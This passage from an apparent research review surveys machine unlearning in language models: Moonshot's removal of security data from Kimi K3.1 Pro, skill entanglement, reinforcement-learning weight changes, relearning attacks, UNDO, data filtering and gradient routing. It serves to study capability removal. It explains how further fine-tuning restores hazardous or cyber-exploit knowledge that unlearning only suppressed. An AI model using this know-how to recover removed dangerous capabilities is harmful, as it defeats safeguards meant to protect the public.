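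None of these comparisons isolates the effect of leaving out the cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and any difference in their size, data or general training could explain a gap between them. Opus 5 could also have learned about security without deliberate training, since its training data includes a large amount of public text from the internet, where people often discuss software flaws.

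The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative about the heavy-training hypothesis. Between the two versions, the number of full exploits in the Firefox test rose from 22 to 131 out of 250, although Anthropic was not trying to improve this skill. A developer who leaves hacking tasks out of training therefore cannot expect hacking skill to stay the same as coding improves.

### Leaving security data out of the later stages

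The Chinese developer Moonshot has published a comparison that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the data. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run or modify them. The launch post on the Kimi site describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once.

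The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that Moonshot attributed this to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier also writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the use of those security tasks.

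Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
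|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap between strong models' scores. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% without the removal and 43% with it.

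This comparison isolates the effect of the security data better than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 because both versions of K3.1 Pro come from the same developer, start from the same model and went through similar training. The security data is the main known difference between them. But AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) calls the unfiltered model only a "similar version", so there may be other differences. The test is also Moonshot's own.

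Separate tests by government institutes confirm that K3 was a weak starting point. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on the simulated company network that Opus 5 completed in 8 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about a rival Chinese model, reports that in the same round of testing K3 produced no full exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest proprietary models averaged 20. Most of K3.1 Pro's skill therefore seems to have come from the extra training, and most of it came even without the security data.

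So much may have remained for at least three reasons. The model may have built the skill out of general coding ability. The filter may have missed relevant material, since a model can learn much the same thing from an ordinary bug report as from a security report. Or K3 may already have learned a good deal about security in pretraining, which the filter did not cover, and needed only better coding and planning to use it. The scores do not show which explanation is right. Filtering from the start of pretraining, which researchers have tried in smaller models, would rule out the third.

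Whichever is right, the released K3.1 Pro shows that exact unlearning, which removes the influence of data, can fall far short of removing a skill that other skills can supply. If the forget set were the security data that Moonshot removed, this model would be roughly the retrained reference, yet it solves 81% of the exploit tasks.

The cuts do not seem to have severely weakened the model's coding. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the model could still have lost some coding ability, and measuring that loss would require running the same tests on the unfiltered version.

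### Which abilities fall together

Moonshot left data out of training, whereas an older experiment tried to remove whole kinds of data from a trained model to see which abilities depended on them. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, targeting 48 datasets that included books, encyclopedia articles, 15 programming languages and 17 types of algorithm. After each removal, they ran 31 tests of the model's abilities.

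Their method alternated between gradient ascent on the target data until the model's predictions on other text got worse, and training on that other text until those predictions recovered. To decide when to stop, the researchers cut the target texts into short pieces and shuffled them, which kept the subject's vocabulary but destroyed the meaning. They stopped unlearning once the model predicted the real texts as badly as the original model predicted the shuffled ones.

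As a check, they removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured perplexity on other subjects. The table gives perplexity after unlearning as a multiple of its original value, so 1 means no change.

| Subject | Perplexity, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (the target) | 5.02 |
| Physics | 1.94 |
| Chemistry | 1.42 |
| Biology | 1.23 |
| Economics | 1.21 |
| Psychology | 1.15 |
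| History | 1.12 |
| Law | 1.08 |
| Linguistics | 1.02 |

Subjects closer to mathematics were damaged more. Zhao, Du and colleagues count the last four subjects as unaffected, but psychology lost nearly as much as economics, which they count as affected, so the damage is better described as a gradual decline than as a split into two groups. Some of what physics lost may also have been correctly removed.

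The main experiments showed that coding and mathematics are closely linked. Only removing code or mathematical texts had much effect on the model's ability to write programs, and removing algorithms did more harm than removing any particular programming language. Across all 48 removals, code generation, basic mathematical reasoning and the handling of long texts rose and fell together. Removing code also harmed the model's understanding of ordinary text.

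Three datasets had especially broad effects. Removing books caused above-average losses in 16 abilities, and removing GitHub code or Shell scripts caused them in 14 each. Shell scripts must be a tiny part of the training data compared with books, so the number of abilities harmed does not depend only on the amount of training. Removing a small dataset can harm many abilities if it trains a skill that many tasks need.

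These results do not show that the abilities share weights, because two abilities may also decline together if both draw on the same data or if some removals damaged the whole model more than others. General damage cannot be the only explanation, since some pairs moved in opposite directions. Removals that harmed code generation, for instance, tended to harm the chaining of facts less. The stopping rule could also have distorted the comparison between datasets. Code is very predictable in its proper order and much less so when shuffled, so the method may have had to change the model more to reach the endpoint for Shell or GitHub than for other data.

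### Switching a skill off through its activations

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to disable a chosen skill without changing the model's weights. They worked with Python programming, school mathematics and seven human languages, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In a small model, they found individual neurons that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. Deleting such a neuron would probably damage both programming and mathematics, so they developed two methods that act on the activations while the model runs.

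The first, Neuron Adjust, records the typical range of each neuron's input on examples of the skill to forget and of the skill to keep. It summarises these by their means, $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$, and their standard deviations, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$. When a new value $v$ looks more typical of the skill to forget, the program usually replaces it with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

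This moves the value into the range for the skill being kept and mirrors it around the middle of that range, so a value that was unusually high for coding becomes unusually low for mathematics. The researchers adjusted only the few per cent of neurons whose means differed most.

The second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in an MLP layer together. It draws a box around the activations that the target skill produces, extending $\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean in each dimension. If the activations for a new prompt fall inside the box, the program stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. In Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 contained the activations for nearly all the mathematics prompts and none of the coding prompts.

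Key Space Detection was the more selective method. On most tasks, it cut performance on the target skill by over 80% and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. This is compatible with the idea that heavily trained skills such as coding and mathematics are too entangled to separate, because recognising that a prompt calls for a skill is much easier than removing the skill. The method filters the model's activations and leaves the weights used to write Python unchanged, so it counts as suppression under the definition used here.

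The filter may also be easier to avoid than the scores suggest. Li, Sun and Weng tested it on problems from the same collections they had used to set the neuron ranges. The filter misses a prompt if a single neuron's activation falls outside its range, so a coding request in an unfamiliar style might get through. They also ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

Li, Sun and Weng's comparison with an earlier method is more informative about entanglement. Selective Pruning, introduced by Pochinkov and Schoots in 2023, deletes the neurons that matter most to the target skill relative to the skill to keep. It removed mathematics while preserving coding. When it was used to remove coding while preserving mathematics, deleting just 0.01% of the neurons made the model produce nonsense. Li, Sun and Weng suspect that the two skills share neurons, but sharing alone does not explain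 why mathematics could be removed without losing coding. Because so few deletions broke all of the model's output, the pruning probably hit neurons that every task needs. If so, the failure comes from a small number of neurons and need not mean that coding is spread through the whole network.

The language experiments give rough evidence about the effect of training frequency. Neuron Adjust removed English, Spanish and Hindi from Llama-3-8B without much harm to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic considerably damaged at least one other language. English dominates the training data of such models and Hindi is far rarer, yet both could be removed fairly cleanly. If heavy training were the main cause of entanglement, removing English should have done the most damage. The researchers did not set out to test this, and languages differ in many ways besides frequency,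 such as which other languages they resemble.

### How much of the network reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning, which rewards some skills directly, left most weights almost unchanged in ten published models, although direct reward might be expected to spread skills widely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' weights before and after this stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

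Some of the ten models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. In the four that generated and scored their own attempts, between 68.5% and 86.0% of the weights stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps.

Training only the weights that changed also seems to be enough to reproduce the result. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training of two models from the start but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were nearly identical to the originals and did at least as well on every test. On one set of mathematics problems, one of them scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original.

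Nearly every layer and every weight matrix contained some of the changed weights, in similar proportions, so there is no single region to cut out, even though the skill changed only a fifth of the weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which studies how to merge models after this kind of training, instead finds most of the changes in the middle layers, but those layers are still a large part of the network.

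Later work also questions how few weights really change. Most models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change registers only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. Reinforcement learning uses small steps because large ones make it unstable, so rounding hides most of the resulting changes. During training, the program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up.

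A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can also miss changes that bfloat16 does record. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next number and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found that fewer weights stayed unchanged in the two models shown below, although reinforcement learning still changed far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that almost all the weights had changed in the precise copy from one training run.

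| What was compared | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Ten published models, fixed tolerance (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 68.5–96.0% |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model, scaled tolerance (*The Path Not Taken*) | 36.3% |
| A 14-billion-parameter model, scaled tolerance (*The Path Not Taken*) | 68.3% |
| Precise copy of the weights in one run (*SparseRL-Sync*) | 0.54% |

So the training signal reaches nearly all the weights, but rounding keeps most of its effects out of the finished model. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same training twice with different random seeds, the two sets of changed weights overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that different runs reuse a structure in the pretrained model. Rounding may also explain part of the overlap. Whether a change survives rounding depends partly on the weight's size, and both runs start with weights of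 the same sizes, so some overlap beyond chance would occur even without such a structure.

A developer who has kept the weights from before reinforcement learning can undo all of its effects by going back to them, but undoing one effect while keeping the rest is harder. In K3.1 Pro, for example, going back to K3 would remove most of the hacking skill along with the gains in coding and everything else. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the weight changes of two separately trained models are almost at right angles. This is weak evidence that subtracting one set of changes would leave the other mostly intact, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and two changes can still interfere through the activations. Training on hundreds of tasks together also produces a single combined change, so there is no separate hacking part to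 subtract.

Researchers cannot tell how hard a rewarded skill is to remove by counting the weights that changed, because a change of any size can be hard to reverse if other skills come to rely on it and easy if none do. A researcher could instead reward the same skill for different lengths of time in copies of one model, apply unlearning until every copy scored equally badly on it, and compare the damage to other skills. The same copies could be used to test whether a habit, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, takes more later training to eliminate when it has been rewarded for longer.

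## Whether the capability is gone or only suppressed

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, small models failed questions about people whose biographies they could still complete. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, restoring a single number brought back much of a suppressed feature.

A model's failure to answer is weak evidence that a capability has been removed, because outputs are easy to change. A model chooses its answer by scoring every possible next token, and a small change to the last layers can reorder the scores without affecting the layers that retrieve the fact. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that accuracy can collapse while a model's internal representations stay largely intact.

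Researchers mostly look for leftover knowledge by training the model a little further. If it regains the capability faster than a model that never had it, some of the original structure probably survived. This comparison is essential because any model can learn the capability with enough training. Memory researchers call the faster relearning "savings", and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that it can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss.

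Another approach is to examine the model's activations, for example with a simple classifier called a probe. A probe can show that information is present, but it can also miss information that is there. Probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, yet carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. Internal measures can still be useful for comparing whole models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that models whose unlearned knowledge was more accessible internally recovered more of it after further training. Among models unlearned with the same method, the correlation was 0.45 or 0.71, depending on the version of the measure. However, the measure could not show that any single fact was gone.

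### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to train a model further without reteaching it the answers. They define removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ are the trained weights and $U$ is the unlearning procedure, the fact is gone when

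$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The unlearned weights would then be no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They unlearned a set of independent facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the remaining fifth must come from knowledge still in the weights.

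The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, and they included dates of historical events and hazardous knowledge. After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models' accuracy on another 157 was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

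That figure slightly overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 60% and guessing gave 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining still brought back most of the dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy fell to 25% on questions the model was meant to keep answering correctly.

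To check that retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, researchers taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. This left the weights that stored the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

A model could still pass this test without having lost the knowledge, for instance if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that coding cannot easily be divided into independent pieces, so training on some of it would teach the rest.

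### Matching a model that never learned the skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied skills by training their own comparison models, called "oracles". In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. In another, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

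They then trained the original model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both the retained and the unwanted data, until the difference was close to zero. This replaced the usual unlearning losses with the best target unlearning could have. They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the oracle in the same way. All three models, including the oracle, behaved almost identically afterward.

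Finally, they trained each model on the unwanted skill for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could get. The original model regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, while the new network learned them about as slowly as the oracle. Both had been trained to copy the oracle, so the difference came from the weights the original model started with.

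A model can therefore meet the behavioural version of the retraining standard almost perfectly and still keep a suppressed skill.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, give a mathematical reason why such a match can break down. Suppose two models always give the same outputs, and each computes them by applying a final linear layer to its internal features $\phi(x)$. If a training step on example $x_i$ updates only that final layer, the output for any input $x$ changes as follows:

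$$f(x)\ \longrightarrow\ f(x)-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x)\big)\,g_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which is the same for both models because their outputs agree. The term in brackets depends on the features. If $x_i$ and $x$ are more similar in one model's features than in the other's, a single step can make the models' outputs differ.

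Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. Models whose features differed more from a retrained model's behaved less like it after partial relearning. They also constructed a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data makes a retrained model rely on a feature that the original never learned. Matching a retrained model can therefore require learning something new as well as forgetting.

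### Partly resetting the network

A new network that copied the oracle was hard to retrain, so Lee, Foote and colleagues tried copying an unlearned model instead. They unlearned the skill with an ordinary method, then distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. The new network was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model, and in some cases it relearned the skill nearly as slowly as the oracle.

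Training a whole new network is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise networks. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the unlearned model as it is, and setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives a completely new network. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained skills, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

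More damage made the skill harder to relearn but took more training to repair. For Korean, robustness to relearning rose roughly in proportion to computation. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 improved it noticeably, while multiplication and division needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

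Heavy training on Korean did not prevent its clean removal. Korean made up half of the pretraining data, so the model had trained on it as heavily as on English. The unlearning step that the team used before UNDO raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Making the removal last, however, took nearly as much computation as retraining.

Arithmetic was harder to separate. The same unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. This fits the idea that damage depends on how closely the skills are related. Lee, Foote and colleagues did not vary the share of Korean or multiplication in the data, so their results don't show whether a rarer skill would have been easier to remove.

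UNDO also did less well on a more realistic task. When Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged model too little to repair it, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

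### How far the weights move, and which ones

Damaging the weights may help because it moves the model away from its starting point. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether this distance matters, using small image classifiers that they could retrain for comparison. In their main experiment, they unlearned 500 photographs of aeroplanes from a network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose unusual photographs because typical ones are trivial to unlearn.

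After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was around 50%, close to the retrained model's. The researchers then trained the models further on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. Under several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The effect was weaker when they used new images instead of ones the network had trained on before.

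Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each model's weights before and after unlearning, $\|\theta_U-\theta_0\|_2$. The methods that moved the weights least were generally the easiest to reverse. They also tested mixtures of two models' weights. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original and the models unlearned with the vulnerable methods. Distance predicted resistance to reversal better than this drop in accuracy did.

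They then designed two methods to increase the distance directly. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the network by training on the retain set. The other trains the network to move away from its original weights while it keeps learning the retain set. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because resistance improved when the researchers increased the distance. However, the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so more lasting removal again came with more damage.

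*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that which weights move matters more than how far they move. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since a large random change to the weights could make the target hard to relearn simply by wrecking the model. Further training on the retain set hardly changes a weight whose input is inactive on that data, so if unlearning edits weights that only the forgotten material uses, this training should leave the edits in place.

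They score each weight by its size and by how active its input is on the forget set compared with the retain set. This gives a map $\mathcal F$ of weights that matter more for the forget set, and a similar map $\mathcal R$ for the retain set. If $D$ contains the squared change to each weight, their predictor is

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. It mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that change all weights slightly, and it is poor at ranking methods within the second group.

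Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also used the maps to choose which weights to set to zero. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the fictitious authors in TOFU. Lower extraction strength means more thorough forgetting. The attack trained each model on both forgotten and retained data.

| Method | Extraction strength before / after the attack | Utility before the attack | Distance moved |
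|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 / 0.071 | 0.596 | – |
| NPO | 0.126 / 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.7 |
| RMU | 0.105 / 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.8 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 / 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 |
| Their pruning method | 0.099 / 0.201 | 0.494 | 81.4 |

The retrained model learned almost nothing from the attack, so most of the increase under RMU must have come from knowledge that RMU had left in place. The new method moved the weights less than Selective Pruning did but resisted the attack slightly better. In a 14-billion-parameter model, it kept the score on cybersecurity questions down after the attack, but unlearning had cut MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%.

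If this account is right, entanglement helps a suppressed capability return. Ordinary training can change the weights that the capability shares with retained abilities, which may undo the edit. Kodama and colleagues saw something similar in their logical formulas, where removed clauses came back more often if they shared variables with other clauses.

### When forgetting cannot be reversed

Xu, Yue and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it can be reversed and whether it severely damages retained abilities. They tested several methods on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both with a single request to forget and with up to 100 in a row.

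The table gives results for gradient ascent on the 6-billion-parameter Yi model after 100 requests. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the texts to forget and 65.5% on the texts to keep. "Internal shift" measures how far the activations moved along their two main directions of variation, averaged over the layers.

| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Internal shift | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning |
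|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 9.6 | 80.8% / 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 11.5 | 80.0% / 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% / 1.8% |

All three models seemed ruined after unlearning, but two recovered almost completely after relearning on the forget set. The internal shift distinguished these two from the third before any relearning. Part of their recovery on the forget set could be new learning, but new learning cannot easily explain their recovery on the retained texts, which were not in the relearning data. The third model did not recover, but it had also lost all its other capabilities.

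Only one method came close to clean removal. It combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that selects influential weights to update. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, so the removal was not clean. Xu, Yue and colleagues also did not retrain this model on any of the forgotten texts, and in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

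Some forgetting may become permanent if ordinary training continues long enough. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained first on data generated by rules at several levels, then on data with some of those rules deleted. The networks quickly stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations changed much more slowly. Between these two changes, they could relearn the higher-level rules much faster than a new network could learn them. This advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning.

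At the lowest level, however, a new network learned the rules within a few steps, while the fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the capability is gone, since a method could pass a relearning test by making the suppression hard to undo.

Fast relearning is also weak evidence that a capability was only suppressed if the rest of the model has stopped working. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that, when trained again on five forgotten examples, models unlearned with two of the methods regained 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than retrained models did, while performing well on retained data. Models unlearned with another method also recovered quickly, but had zero accuracy on retained data.

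### Whether heavier training speeds the return

If heavy training leaves structure that unlearning cannot reach, a heavily trained capability should return faster than a lightly trained one after both have been suppressed equally. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest theoretical claim. It argues that models are "elastic", meaning that further training pulls them back towards the behaviour they learned from the larger dataset.

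Their theorem treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Let $D_1$ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, $D_2$ a small one used for fine-tuning, and $D_3$ an even smaller one that disturbs the model. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1$$

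where $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a million of fine-tuning, $k$ is a million, so the disturbance should harm what the model learned in fine-tuning about a million times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

This would explain why so little training reverses unlearning, since unlearning is usually a short period of fine-tuning after an enormous amount of pretraining. But the theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together as well as its size allows, so the order of training makes no difference, whereas in practice recent training often has a larger effect. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main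 limitation.

Researchers tested whether moving back towards the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and training each one on text generated by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the losses may differ only because the earlier checkpoints' text was easier to predict.

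In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more training on the desired behaviour lost it faster and ended up further in the opposite direction. They interpret this as a return to the pretrained model. The result is evidence against the hypothesis, because the more heavily trained behaviour was easier to reverse.

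They also repeated the experiment with TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The models with more pretraining lost the fine-tuned behaviour faster at first, but the decline then slowed more. This comparison varies the total amount of pretraining rather than how often one capability appears in it, so the models trained for longer also had more training on whatever competes with the target.

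If the spring law also held for individual capabilities, a capability trained on 100 times as much data as another would change about one-hundredth as much under the same disturbance. That would support the first link in the hypothesis, that heavy training stores a capability more strongly, but it would not show whether the capability spreads or becomes entangled. The law describes the effect of a disturbance unrelated to either dataset, while unlearning deliberately targets one capability.

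Deeb and Roger make a more direct comparison by unlearning both facts from pretraining and invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Under two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35% for the birthdays and at least 88% for the pretrained facts. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is little better than guessing. The third method, RMU, left both kinds of fact recoverable. The model had probably seen many of the pretrained facts far more often, so the hypothesis predicts the difference under the first two methods. But the birthdays also came later in training and had no connection to anything else the model knew, and they were the only fine-tuned dataset. At the least, the result suggests that experiments that unlearn facts from fine-tuning, including those on TOFU, may make removal look easier than it is.

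No published study seems to have varied how often a fact or skill appears in training and then measured how quickly it returns after unlearning. Such a study would have to suppress frequent and rare targets to the same probability, not just the same accuracy. If the frequent targets still returned faster, they must have left some trace in the network beyond what that probability reflects.

Methods already exist for finding what remains of a suppressed capability. Researchers could retrain a model on some of the suppressed facts and test it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did, and compare the results with models that never saw any of those facts. To find which layers hold the advantage, they could borrow a technique from *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studies speech models that learned one language and then trained on another. The paper swapped groups of layers between these models and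 models without the first language, then measured how quickly each combination learned the first language. The same swap between models trained on frequent and rare facts could show whether heavy training leaves traces in more layers.

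## Training so that a capability can be taken out later

Most of the methods described so far start from a model trained in the ordinary way. They tend to leave traces of the capability, damage the model's other abilities, or, like UNDO at its strongest, take nearly as much compute as retraining. Ordinary training may be part of the problem, because it lets every example change every weight. Developers who know in advance what they will want to remove can use methods that train the model differently. These methods would help little if heavy training always spread a capability through the network, so they also test whether it does.

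### Leaving the data out

The simplest approach is to leave the unwanted data out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They had another language model list keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these keywords, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged, which lowered the share removed in that stage to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

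The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so an attacker with more resources might get further.

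When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the general ability to read a text and reason from it. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, made the models less able to use information supplied this way. But no defence they tested held up when the model was both trained further and given the information in the prompt.

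Filters also make mistakes, and a model still learns from any target text they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous text at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn a capability from short stretches inside longer documents, so a filter that drops whole documents must discard a lot of useful text to catch them. The paper filters individual tokens instead, aiming to keep a model ignorant of medicine but good at biology.

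### Reserving part of the network

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted data but controls which weights it can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) adds extra neurons to some layers, directs what the model learns from chosen tokens into them, and deletes those neurons after training. The test used a small model trained on children's stories, and the target for removal was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland (20% of the data). When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed the target better than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

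Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), from Shilov and colleagues, is a stricter version, and the one that Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer. In the main experiment this was 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which are units that work side by side in an attention layer. The program then treats three groups of text differently:

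| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Whole network runs | Reserved part only |
| Labelled with confidence as something else | Reserved part set to zero | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | All |

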